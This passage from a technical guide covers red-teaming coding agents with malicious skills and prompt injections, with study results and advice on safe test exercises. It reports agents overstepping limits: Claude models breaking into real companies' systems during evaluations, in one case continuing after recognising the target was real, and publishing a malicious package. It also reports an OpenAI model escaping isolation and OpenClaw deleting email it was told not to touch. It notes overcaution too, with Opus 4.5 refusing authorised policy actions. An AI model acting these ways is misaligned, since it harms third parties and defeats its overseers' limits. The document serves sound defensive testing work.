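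5. **Record everything.** The tester needs the agent's full transcript and a log of file accesses, new processes and network connections, including those of any program that the script starts.
6. **Score the run** by a rule written down beforehand.

An agent that reads the canary file normally sends the contents to the company that hosts its model, so that the model can process them. A simple search of outgoing traffic in the network log would wrongly flag this as a leak. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring traffic to the agent's own model service when they verify their samples.

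Testers usually let the agent run commands without asking for approval, since nobody is there to answer. Kuang and colleagues turned off the approval prompts, and also turned off the built-in sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their results therefore apply to unattended agents. A person reading the prompts might have stopped some of the attacks.

### Four outcomes that reports often merge

| Outcome | What the transcript contains | What the logs contain |
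|---|---|---|
| The agent never used the skill | No sign of the skill's instructions | No access to SKILL.md |
| The agent refused | An explanation of the threat and a refusal | SKILL.md opened, harmful step absent |
| The agent warned but carried on | A warning | Harmful step started |
| The harmful effect occurred | Possibly nothing unusual | Canary received by the team's server |

If a report divides runs only into successful and failed attacks, an agent that never opened the skill gets the same credit as one that recognised the attack. An agent can also give a warning and leak data in the same run, so it's better to score what the agent says separately from whether the attack works. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of coding agents working in poisoned code repositories, does this. It counts a theft only if the data reached the attacker's server, and an alert only if the agent explicitly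 identified something suspicious. It also counts the runs in which the user's task succeeded and the attack failed, which is the outcome a company wants.

An agent can refuse to reveal a secret and still leak it later. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), where one language model attacks another over several turns, Claude Opus 4.6 refused a direct request for a credential but included the password in a later explanation.

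Some runs fit none of the four rows. The agent may attempt the attack and fail, the connection to the model may break, or the model's provider may block the request before the model answers. Kuang and colleagues tell their AI judge to distinguish the model's refusals from provider blocks, test system faults and ordinary failures to do the task.

### Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with planted credentials

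After their scanner trial, Chen and colleagues put malicious skills in a container with fake credentials, a canary and an isolated network, then let a model run there as an agent with tools.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 150 | 236 |
| Types of attack | 8, all in code | 16 |
| Recognised the threat (code attacks) | 69.3% | 29.6% |
| Leaked the canary | 1 run (0.7%) | 12 runs (5.1%) |

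Opus 4.6 refused outright in 17 of its 150 runs (11.3%). The most common outcome, in roughly 87 runs, was that it mentioned the threat but partly went ahead, according to Chen and colleagues. Together these make up 69.3% of runs, and calling that the refusal rate would overstate it about sixfold. Still, Opus 4.6 almost never leaked the canary.

The recognition rates are less reliable than the leak counts because Chen and colleagues classified a model as aware of the threat if its output contained words such as "malicious", "payload", "credential" or "warning". They could therefore have counted an agent that merely announced it was loading the credential file, and missed one that called the script "odd" and stopped.

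The two models also faced different samples. Chen and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 before expanding their dataset and Gemini 2.5 Pro afterwards, and they call the comparison preliminary. On code attacks alone, Gemini's leak rate was 5.6%. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so Opus 4.6 probably did better on these attacks. But their reported "7×" difference is very imprecise, because Opus 4.6's single leak in 150 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 3.7%.

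Another 30 Gemini runs failed because of the network isolation, and the 5.1% rate leaves them out. If all 30 had leaked, the rate would have been 16%. Both models are now old, so these numbers are a poor guide to how current agents would behave.

Opus 4.6 recognised 84% of the attacks encrypted with RSA but only 32% of those written as plain commands, though its runs included only about 19 samples of each type. Plain commands also caused five of Gemini's 12 leaks. The pattern may persist in later models, because encrypted code in a skill looks suspicious in itself, whereas a plain command looks like ordinary work. A team should therefore include some undisguised attacks in its suite and not assume that agents will recognise them easily.

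### Harmful instructions in otherwise legitimate skills

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), which inserted harmful instructions into 23 skills and paired each instruction with ordinary tasks, for 202 combinations. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its maker's own coding agent. Another language model then judged whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the attack.

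Thirty of the instructions are obviously harmful, such as those to delete the user's files or encrypt them for ransom. The other 41 are "contextual", meaning the action could be legitimate. Uploading every edited document to a backup server, for example, is fine if the company owns the server. Schmotz and colleagues tested the contextual instructions under three conditions: no policy, a policy in the agent's standing instructions that forbids the action, and one that authorises it. Under the authorising policy, the agent should do what the skill says.

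The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out the inserted instruction. The last column gives the share of user tasks completed in the contextual tests without a policy.

| Model | Obvious harm | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, forbidden | Contextual, authorised | User's task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 57.6 | 45.3 | 74.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 85.6 | 93.5 |
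| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 59.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 68.3 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 30.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 | 96.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 96.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 64.8 |

(The paper's main text gives higher rates for contextual attacks, such as 41% for Haiku 4.5. The figures here come from its full results.)

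A written policy helped some models much more than others. Forbidding the action cut GPT-5.2's rate from 30.2% to 6.5% but barely changed Gemini 3 Pro's. A company that relies on such a policy should test it with the model it uses.

Opus 4.5 followed authorised instructions less often than instructions that no policy mentioned. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that a policy vouching for the action made the model more suspicious, and in one transcript the model labelled the policy itself an attack. This behaviour is safe in a test but would frustrate a company with a real backup server.

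The results also support building two versions of the invoice skill, one with the attack in SKILL.md and one with it in a script. Contextual attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful part was in a script and 53.8% when it was in SKILL.md. For obvious attacks, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. In many cases, the agent ran the script without checking it first.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could also edit the skill's description, which the agent reads at start-up. In a test with three models, adding one sentence to the description raised the average attack success rate from 46.8% to 64.5% with no policy, and from 26.1% to 43.7% with a forbidding policy. A test suite that only alters the body of SKILL.md will miss this effect.

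### When "exploited" means that the agent said it would

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, a study carried out with the Australian toll-road company Transurban. They took 471 commands from a public library of attack techniques and had six language models each write an innocent-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a mandatory step before any other work. They then asked two coding agents to build a simple web app in a folder containing the file.

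Yang and colleagues report that skill files exploited Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3 Flash) in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in about 74%. They counted a run as exploited if the agent said it would run the command or confirmed that it had. They also looked for independent evidence that a command had run, and found it in one of 5,629 runs.

Their explanation is that the sandbox was restrictive and that each run ended after 120 seconds, often before the command could finish. This is plausible, and an agent that announces it will run a malicious command has failed to spot the problem. But the experiment can't show how often harm would have followed.

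The request also made the agents unusually likely to comply, because it included instructions to read every file, review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps. An employee who just asks for a web app might get a different result.

Of the 843 runs that Yang and colleagues did not count as exploited, the agent explicitly recognised an attack in only 112, or 13%. In half of the 843, it never mentioned the mandatory step. Qwen Code skipped the step in 74 runs because it seemed irrelevant to a web app, which is sensible but wouldn't help against an attack disguised as part of the task. Qwen Code was not exploited in 26% of its runs, but this was mostly due to inattention, so the figure overstates its resistance to attacks.

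### Results for newer models

Kuang and colleagues tested three models from 2026 in three agent programs: Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. In 450 cases, they placed hostile instructions in nine kinds of location, such as files, web content and the agent's memory. Skills account for 50 of the cases. An attack counts as successful only if the logs or the machine's final state confirm the harmful effect, which is a much stricter test than whether the agent says it will carry out the attack.

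Across all nine locations, attacks succeeded in 58.8% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, 49.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4% with Claude Opus 5. These rates probably overstate how often a fresh attack would work, because Kuang and colleagues kept a case only if it had succeeded in at least two of three trial runs. They used the same model and agent program for all those trials, so the selection may also have biased the comparison against whichever model they used.

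Opus 5's low rate partly reflects tasks it didn't complete, since stopping early makes an agent harder to attack but also less useful. Opus 5 completed 73% of the users' tasks in Claude Code, but only 30% in OpenClaw and 27% in Codex, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed 63% and 69%.

Opus 5 also has a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. Of the roughly 60 attacks that worked on it, 17 were of one type, in which content from the network led the agent to delete or corrupt something important. In Claude Code, all ten attacks of this type succeeded.

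Kuang and colleagues attribute some of Opus 5's resistance to safety mechanisms that interrupt risky operations. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents find software vulnerabilities, the provider's safety system stepped in during 42 of 99 runs with Opus 5 in Claude Code, and the agent still triggered the vulnerability in seven of those 42. These blocks offer real protection, but they come from the provider, and a customer with permission to do security work may not get the same ones. A team should record them separately from the model's own refusals.

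*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed real attacks that people had hidden in text on GitHub. Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast model, did so in one case in five. An agent has more reason to trust an installed skill than a stranger's text, so the same models might do worse against malicious skills. Small models aren't always more vulnerable, though. In Skill-Inject, Haiku 4.5 resisted more attacks than any of the larger models in the table.

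### Sources of error

**Chance** affects the results because an agent can behave differently each time it gets the same skill and task. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers obtained a secret from Opus 4.6 in 9 of 15 trials and from GPT-5.4 in 1 of 15. The 95% interval for the attackers' success rate against Opus 4.6 ran from 36% to 80%. In a repeat with 60 trials per model, they succeeded 30 times against Opus 4.6 and 6 times against GPT-5.4, so the difference was real, but 15 trials were too few to show its size.

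If an attack works 30% of the time, a team that tests it once will miss it 70% of the time. Five runs reduce that to 17%, and ten runs to 3%. A team therefore needs to run each test skill several times, although repeats don't count as extra skills when it estimates how many attacks would get through. This is true even with the model's randomness set to zero. Yang and colleagues used that setting and still warn that results can vary between runs.

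Schmotz and colleagues tried four wordings of the user's task and found no significant difference in the results. Moving the harmful instruction to five different positions in the file had a larger effect. Sonnet 4.5 carried out 46.3% of obvious attacks in single runs, while 66.7% succeeded in at least one of the five positions. The second figure comes from a smaller set of attacks, so the two aren't strictly comparable. If each position had given an independent 46.3% chance, about 95% of attacks would have succeeded at least once. Some instructions evidently work almost anywhere in the file and others almost nowhere, so a team learns more from writing new attacks than from moving old ones.

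The finding about task wording may not apply to tasks that don't suit the skill, because all four versions tested suited it. The safest choice is to copy real staff requests.

Network isolation protects systems outside the sandbox but can stop an attack halfway, as it may have done in Chen and colleagues' 30 failed runs. A stand-in server inside the sandbox solves this by accepting and recording whatever the script sends. If the attack downloads a second program, the server can supply a harmless one that leaves a marker. The attack then runs to the end without any data leaving the sandbox.

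**Time limits** have a similar effect, especially on attacks that need a second session. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) studies skills that leave behind a file which causes harm later. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the injection was in the skill's instructions, 57% when it was in code and 48% when in other bundled files.

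**Judgement by another model** may be the largest source of error. Yang and colleagues gave the same Qwen Code transcripts to three small models and asked whether the agent had declared that it would run the command or confirmed running it. The first model classified 94.8% of the runs as yes, the second 72.3% and the third 22.4%. Qwen Code often mentioned the command and then moved on without clearly committing to run it, so the question was ambiguous. In early runs, one judge also produced false supporting quotations for most of the successes it reported, so Yang and colleagues added a check that each quotation appeared in the transcript.

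When Yang and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, to settle disagreements, its labels matched a human's less well than the majority vote of the three small models did. It tended to judge what eventually happened instead of declared intent, which was what the question asked about. Under the human labels, Qwen Code's rate was 70.9%, close to the rate from the majority vote.

A team can avoid much of this by checking logs for any harm that leaves a trace and using a model only to interpret what the agent says. The logs need enough detail to show the harm. Schmotz and colleagues gave their judge the agent's shell history, which records that a script started but not what it did.

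### Control runs for a low leak rate

If the invoice skill leaks its canary in none of 20 runs, the agent may have resisted the attack or been unable to complete it. In Skill-Inject, GPT-4 had the lowest attack success rate of any model because many of the long skill files didn't fit in its context. It often missed both the attack and the instructions for the user's task, and it completed the fewest tasks.

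*SkillShield* (2026) tests protective skills that make coding agents more cautious. With one such skill installed, a GPT model refused only 0.1% of harmful requests, yet 92.5% of its attempts failed to complete the attack. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the skill steered the model towards harmless actions or the model tried to do harm and failed.

The test skill itself may also be broken. A typing error in the script or a missing program in the container produces the same zero as a perfectly cautious agent. Three control runs separate these explanations:

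| Control run | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The tester runs the script by hand in the same container, under the agent's account | The sample is broken or the sandbox is blocking it, so the 20 runs say nothing about the agent |
| The user openly asks the agent to read a harmless file and upload it to the team's server | The agent may lack the ability or the tools to carry out the attack |
| The agent does the same task with a copy of the skill from which the tester has removed the attack | Something other than the attack is causing the refusal or failure |

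Running the script by hand is the quickest check and should come first. A prompt injection has no script to run, so testers rely mainly on openly asking the agent to perform the action. The request should come from the user in ordinary words. A policy that authorises the action is a poor substitute, since Opus 4.5 obeyed such policies only 1.4% of the time even though it was clearly able to carry out the actions.

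EvoRiskBench includes only cases that had already worked at least twice on some agent, so when one fails on Opus 5, a broken sample is unlikely to be the reason. A team can get the same assurance by first running its test skills on an agent known to obey them.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* shows why testers need the copy without the attack. Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 16. When the researchers removed the hidden text, six of the Opus refusals and four of the Sonnet refusals persisted. The visible text was apparently enough to trigger these, so they are not evidence that the models noticed an attack.

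If the invoice skill passes all three controls, the 20 clean runs are evidence that the agent resists it, although the true leak rate for that skill could still plausibly be as high as 14%. If the agent is unable to carry out the open request, the team should repeat the test after every model upgrade, because a more capable model may be able to complete the theft.

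## Running a test exercise in a working deployment

The invoice skill might leak no data in a sandbox but still leak it from an employee's machine, where the agent has more tools and runs behind the company's own firewall. A team needs to run an exercise in the working deployment to find out. A mistake during the exercise could expose real data, so most of the work comes before anyone installs a skill.

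### Precedents from ordinary security testing

Atomic Red Team is a free library of short tests, each imitating one technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Red Canary, the security company that supports the library, reports in *Test your endpoint and identity security with open source tools* that each test takes under five minutes to run. Atomic Red Team's *Getting started* describes installing whatever the test depends on, running the attack commands, noting what the security tools recorded, and then running the clean-up commands. Because each test covers one technique, a failure points to a specific gap.

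Atomic Red Team also suggests that, after a detection, the team ask how quickly it came, whether it needed a human analyst, and how long containment and recovery took. Another suggested question is whether the number of false alarms would still be bearable if the team added similar rules for many more techniques.

Breach-and-attack simulation products automate this kind of test. Donohue, in *Run Atomic Red Team tests with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, describes how Microsoft added a set of Atomic Red Team tests to its security product for company computers, and customers can start one in four clicks. But the product's maker knows exactly which tests its customers will run, so a good result may not carry over to other attacks.

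The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya et al., 2008), from the US standards institute NIST, is a useful source of rules for keeping a test safe. The guide is much older than agent skills, and Atomic Red Team covers Windows, macOS, Linux and cloud threats, so a team has to adapt both.

### Written authorisation and scope

NIST recommends written rules of engagement, signed by at least the test team leader and the organisation's senior management. The rules should state unambiguously which activities are allowed and which are forbidden. For example, "Test skills may read this one canary file and nothing else" is clear and can be checked against the script, whereas "Test skills must not touch sensitive data" is too vague.

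The rules also need a list of systems that the test must not touch. NIST gives the example of a payroll database that is too important to risk. The list has to account for everything the agent can reach, because a laptop may be in scope while the agent on it has a login to the payroll system. OWASP warns that a malicious skill installed by one developer can affect a whole shared workspace, so the team should find out which other agents load skills from the same folder.

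If somebody else owns part of the network, NIST expects that owner to consent in writing too. An agent may depend on a cloud host, a model provider and a messaging service. The company can authorise a test of its own agents but not an attack on those services, and even a harmless test may look like an attack to the people monitoring them. The company should check each provider's terms and ask the provider about anything unclear.

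NIST advises involving lawyers in every intrusive test, partly for privacy reasons. Agent transcripts can contain employees' emails and customers' documents, so the plan should state who may read the transcripts and when the team will delete them.

The plan should also state who knows about the exercise. NIST observes that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before an announced test and loosen them again afterwards. The people who answer alerts therefore shouldn't know the date, though senior management must. A reasonable compromise for employees is to ask for volunteers and tell them that a test skill will appear on their agent sometime that month. The report on the exercise should describe what happened without naming the person who clicked "approve".

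### A copy first, then a small part of production

NIST suggests using a separate copy of the system, with false data, when a test could expose sensitive information or interrupt work. But copies usually differ from the original, so a test on a copy can miss weaknesses.

A faithful copy of an agent deployment needs the same model, agent version, settings, installed skills, network rules and log collection. The team can't easily copy the staff, who have their own approval habits and are busy with other things. A sensible plan is to run every test skill in the copy first to check that it behaves as designed, then install the safest ones on a few volunteers' agents in production to see whether anyone notices them.

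**Fake credentials** should be keys that no service accepts, with a different key for each skill and machine. The script must read only the file that holds its fake key. ClawHavoc's malware collected every secret it could find, and a test skill that did the same in production would collect real keys too. OpenClaw puts API keys in an environment that a script can inherit, so a test script shouldn't read its environment either.

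The test skill should send the canary to a server that the team owns, outside the company's firewall. If the server is inside the firewall, the exercise doesn't test the limits on outgoing traffic. The server should record canaries and immediately discard anything else, in case a mistake sends it real data.

### Three breaches during Anthropic's evaluations

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the models had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment.

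In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company but found a real one with the same name online. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, found a fictional document that told new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials from that company, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

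In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the six affected ones. That ratio can't be used to estimate how often an exercise with test skills would go wrong, because these models were told to attack and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse. But several of the mistakes would be easy to repeat with skills.

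A test skill that mentions an invented package or web address is dangerous if somebody else can register the name. The team should register each of these names itself or use one that nobody can register, like the example.com address in Cisco's sample. The team should also check that its fictional companies don't share names with real ones.

Testers should check the network themselves rather than rely on a description of it. Anthropic believes that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped surface the problem sooner. In a skill exercise, someone can log in to the test machine under the agent's account and try to reach the company's real systems and a few outside addresses. Only the planned connections should work.

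Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if its instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope. In a skill exercise, that explanation could reveal the test, and an agent that knows about the test may behave differently, so the network has to enforce the scope instead.

The team also can't count on outsiders to report a mistake. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until July 23, and neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

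Even careful checks may not contain a very capable model. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry, but says they show the risk is real. An agent only sorting invoices has much less reason to look for a way out than one told to break in.

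### Expectations, a stop rule and a log

Before the exercise, the team writes down what it expects each control to do with each skill, and which record would prove it. For the invoice skill, it might expect the following:

- The scanner passes the skill with a warning.
- The agent runs the script.
- The sandbox lets the script read the canary, because the file is among the invoices.
- The firewall drops the connection and logs the attempt.
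- An alert reaches the analyst on duty within 15 minutes.

The team expects the scanner, the agent and the sandbox to let the attack continue, which is fine if the company has accepted that and relies on the firewall to stop it. Naming the expected record in advance also keeps the team from wrongly concluding that the firewall blocked the attack. If the canary never arrives but the firewall has no log entry, the server may have been down.

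A **stop rule** lists the events that end the exercise and the people who can halt it. Reasonable triggers are a real credential or real data leaving the company, a test skill on a machine outside the scope, a canary at an address the team doesn't own, and signs of a genuine intruder. NIST also says the rules should include a process for resuming the test, so that nobody restarts it too early out of impatience.

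The team has to be able to stop an agent quickly. OWASP recounts how Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta AI, asked OpenClaw to review an email inbox without taking any action, but OpenClaw deleted large volumes of email before somebody killed the process. The team should rehearse cutting off an agent's network access and ending its processes.

A real attack can happen during the exercise, and at first the response team won't know whether it is seeing the attack or the test. One trusted person who isn't answering the alerts should hold a list of every test skill's fingerprint, every canary and every machine involved. That person steps in if the response team is about to shut down an important system or report a breach to an outside body. NIST asks for this arrangement in unannounced tests, mainly to prevent false reports to outsiders.

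NIST also allows administrators to configure their monitoring to ignore the testers' machines where that suits the test's goals, but doing so would defeat the purpose of a test of monitoring.

Finally, the testers log the time, the machine, the skill and the action at every step. They need accurate times to measure how long an alert took, and a full record makes it easier to show that they didn't cause an unrelated outage.

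### Clean-up that reaches the agent's memory

Deleting the skill folder is only a small part of the clean-up. Before the exercise, the team should save a copy of the agent's memory files, identity files, start-up settings and scheduled jobs. Afterwards, it should compare the copy with the current versions. Restoring the backup is safer than editing the files by hand, although it also erases anything useful the agent saved in the meantime.

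Cleanup can easily miss some leftovers. In OpenClaw, according to OWASP, a skill in the workspace folder takes precedence over a built-in one, so a test skill may have replaced a legitimate skill that the user needs back. Old conversations can still contain the harmful instruction, and an agent that searches its history may find it again. The team also needs to reverse its own changes, including temporary accounts, firewall openings and scanner exemptions, since an exemption left in place is a real weakness.

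LimaCharlie, a security platform that runs Atomic Red Team tests, separates the optional clean-up after each test from the clean-up of the whole machine. The same separation suits test skills. A skill that tests persistence can never succeed if the team cleans up automatically after every run, because nothing survives to the second session. The clean-up has to wait until the team has checked in a new session whether the agent still follows the planted instruction.

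After the clean-up, the tester opens one more session to check for traces of the test. The server should also keep listening for a few weeks, because a canary that arrives after the exercise means a copy of a test skill is still running somewhere.

### Why each control needs its own test

Suppose the team submits 20 test skills and the admission check stops 14. Only six then test the agent, the sandbox and the firewall. If the firewall blocks all six, it could still plausibly miss up to 39% of similar attacks, by the formula given earlier. If all 20 had reached the firewall and it had blocked them all, the limit would be 14%.

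Those six are also an unusual group, because the scanner couldn't recognise them. They are the right skills for testing what happens when an attack gets past the scanner, but they don't show what would happen with the other 14 if the scanner failed or an employee bypassed it by copying a skill into the folder by hand.

So the exercise needs two rounds. In the first, every control works normally. In the second, the team lets in the 14 blocked skills by written agreement. It should exempt only those exact files, on the test agents only and with an expiry date, because switching off the scanner would expose the company to real malicious skills during the test.

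The same problem affects later defenses such as the firewall, which has nothing to block if the agent refuses the attack. In that case, the tester can run the script by hand under the agent's account, as in the control runs described earlier, and record that the attack bypassed the agent.

### An invented exercise with 20 test skills

A company builds five test skills for each of four attacks. The first group asks for a fake prerequisite, a harmless program that leaves a marker. In the second, a script sends a canary to the team's server. The third tries the same theft through written instructions, and two of its skills use an outside service that the firewall permits. The fourth writes a harmless instruction into the agent's memory.

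In round 1, all controls work normally. In round 2, all 20 skills are already past the admission check, and the team runs each one three times and keeps the worst result. "Blocked" means the agent or the user declined the harmful step. "Contained" means the step started but the sandbox or the firewall prevented the harm. "Noticed" means an alert reached a member of the security staff who identified the skill.

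| Attack | Admission check stopped it (round 1) | Blocked (round 2) | Contained (round 2) | Succeeded (round 2) | Noticed (round 2) | Median time to alert | Median time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake prerequisite | 5 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 min | 50 min |
| Theft by script | 5 of 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 min | 45 min |
| Theft by written instruction | 1 of 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 h | 5 h |
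| Change to agent memory | 3 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | No alert | Testers removed them |
| **Total** | **14 of 20** | **6** | **7** | **7** | **9** | | |

Both times start when the agent loads the skill. The removal time ends only when the skill is off every agent and somebody has revoked the canary.

Round 2 exposes the company's most serious gap. The sandbox has to let the agent write to its own memory, and no alert watches that file, so four of the five memory attacks succeeded. In round 1, only two of them got past the scanner, and the team might have dismissed those as odd cases. (Four out of five is still a small sample, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. But the team doesn't need a precise rate to know that it should start monitoring the file.)

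For the nine skills that caused an alert, the median time to alert was five minutes. The other 11 never caused one, so the median for all 20 skills is longer than the exercise itself. Even a skill that the agent refused needs an alert, because the same skill may be on a colleague's machine.

The company should also install a harmless version of each test skill to check for false alarms. If the new alert on memory files goes off whenever an agent saves a note, analysts will soon ignore it.

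After fixing a problem, the team should repeat the original test exactly, because NIST points out that only an identical test can verify the fix. Unless a gap is dangerous, administrators can wait until the round ends to repair it, so that every skill in the round runs in the same deployment.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

In round 1, the admission check missed six of 20 skills, or 30%. In round 2, the later controls together missed seven of 20, or 35%. If these misses were independent, 10.5% of the skills, or about two, would get past every control. Suppose that four actually did in round 1, two of them thefts by written instruction and two memory attacks. With numbers this small, chance would produce an overlap of four or more about 8% of the time, but there is also a more general reason to expect it.

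If three controls miss 10%, 30% and 20% of attacks, and their failures are independent, then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6% of attacks get past all three, or six out of 1,000. But if the second and third controls also miss all 100 of the attacks that the first one misses, then 100 get through, or 10%. The share can't be higher than that, because the first control stops the other 900.

The correct calculation is

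P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

Controls often fail together because the same attacks are hard for all of them. Imagine that one attack in five looks like the skill's ordinary work and sends data through a permitted service:

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Scanner misses | Agent carries it out | Firewall misses | All three fail |
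|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ordinary work | 20% | 45% | 90% | 60% | 24.3% |
| Everything else | 80% | 1.25% | 15% | 10% | 0.02% |
| **All attacks** | **100%** | **10%** | **30%** | **20%** | **4.9%** |

The overall miss rates are the same as before, and failures are independent within each row. Yet 4.9% of attacks get through, about eight times the 0.6% obtained by multiplying the overall miss rates.

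A scanner and an agent that use the same language model are especially likely to share blind spots. NIST notes a similar problem with false alarms, where a second automated tool used to check the first often makes the same mistakes.

The overlap can also be smaller than chance would predict if the controls have opposite weaknesses. In MalSkillBench, most scanners did worst on written instructions, while the agents in Skill-Inject were more likely to carry out attacks in scripts. For the three controls above, the share of attacks that gets past all of them could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

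An exercise with 20 skills is too small to show where in that range a company falls. Even if the true figure were 10%, there would be a 12% chance that none of the 20 got through.

A better method combines scanner trials with the exercise. Scanner trials take little effort, so the team can run several hundred malicious skills through the scanner and collect those it misses. The team then rebuilds a sample of them with canaries and harmless effects, confirms that the scanner still misses them, and uses them in the exercise. If the scanner misses 10% of the large set, and nine of 30 rebuilt skills get past all the later controls, an estimated 10% × 30% = 3% of attacks would get past the whole chain. The two rates can be multiplied because the team measured the later controls on attacks that the scanner had already missed. The estimate still depends on how closely the set resembles the attacks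 the company will face.

### Demonstrations on public registries

*Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester who has since become OpenClaw's security representative, published a proof-of-concept backdoored skill that many users downloaded. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR released a fake skill that was designed to be harmless and collected users' email addresses. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

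Demonstrations like these can alert a registry's operators and users to a real weakness, but people who install a skill from a public registry have not agreed to take part in a test. Any email addresses the skill collects are personal data, even if the collector means no harm. A company that discovers the skill can't immediately tell it from an attack, and may spend days investigating and changing passwords.

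They also can't replace a company's own exercise. The publisher can count the agents that contact its server, but it doesn't see the installations that a scanner stopped, the agents that refused or the connections that a firewall dropped. Without those counts, it can't calculate a success rate from the 26,000 contacts. A company can't tell from the total whether its own agents were included or which of its controls failed. The publisher also can't clean up strangers' machines.

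A company's own test skills should stay off public registries for the same reasons. Cisco's harmless samples were installed dozens of times there, and the package in Anthropic's incident ran on 15 systems within about an hour. A private registry or a local folder is enough for nearly every test in this section. If the company wants to test a public registry's screening, it needs the operator's written consent and a way to keep anyone else from installing the skill.

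## What a good result against known attacks does not show

Suppose the company in the invented exercise fixes its gaps and repeats the exercise, and its controls stop all 20 test skills. The result is evidence that the controls would stop the next real attack only if that attack resembles the test skills, each of which imitates an attack that somebody had already described. It also matters why the controls stopped the test skills, because a scanner that recognised a particular file may not recognise the next one.

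### Overall recall as a weighted sum

Controls rarely catch every type of attack equally well. If type *i* makes up a share *s*ᵢ of all attacks, and a control catches a fraction *r*ᵢ of that type, its overall recall is

*R* = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ

where the shares add up to 1. A team can estimate each *r* by testing. The shares depend on what attackers do, so testing the control can't reveal them.

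VirusTotal's results on the 703 wild samples in MalSkillBench show how much the shares matter. Guo and colleagues report its recall for the four behaviours with at least 15 wild samples, and the table's last row follows from its overall recall.

| Behaviour | Wild samples | Share | VirusTotal's recall | Contribution to overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware delivery | 609 | 86.6% | 99.3% | 86.1 points |
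| Credential theft | 33 | 4.7% | 9.1% | 0.4 |
| Data exfiltration | 18 | 2.6% | 16.7% | 0.4 |
| Privilege escalation | 15 | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.1 |
| All others | 28 | 4.0% | about 21% | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **703** | **100%** | **87.9%** | **87.9 points** |

VirusTotal caught 618 of the 703 skills, and 605 of those delivered malware. It caught only 13 of the 94 skills that did not deliver malware. If the four named behaviours were equally common, its recall on them would be about 33%, the average of 99.3%, 9.1%, 16.7% and 6.7%. Although the last three figures come from only 66 skills, VirusTotal caught just seven of them, so its true recall on similar skills is probably no higher than 21%.

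The 88% figure depends on the habits of the two accounts that published most of the samples found in the wild, and the 33% figure depends on an arbitrary choice of equal weights, so neither is the right figure for a particular company.

Merging more collections doesn't establish how common each attack type is either. *MaliciousSkillBench* could assign attack types to 4,983 of its 7,505 malicious skills. Two-thirds of these (3,320) ran or delivered harmful code, but 2,755 of those 3,320 came from a single source, so different sources would have given different shares.

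New types of attack are missing from the sum altogether. If they make up a share *q* of future attacks, then

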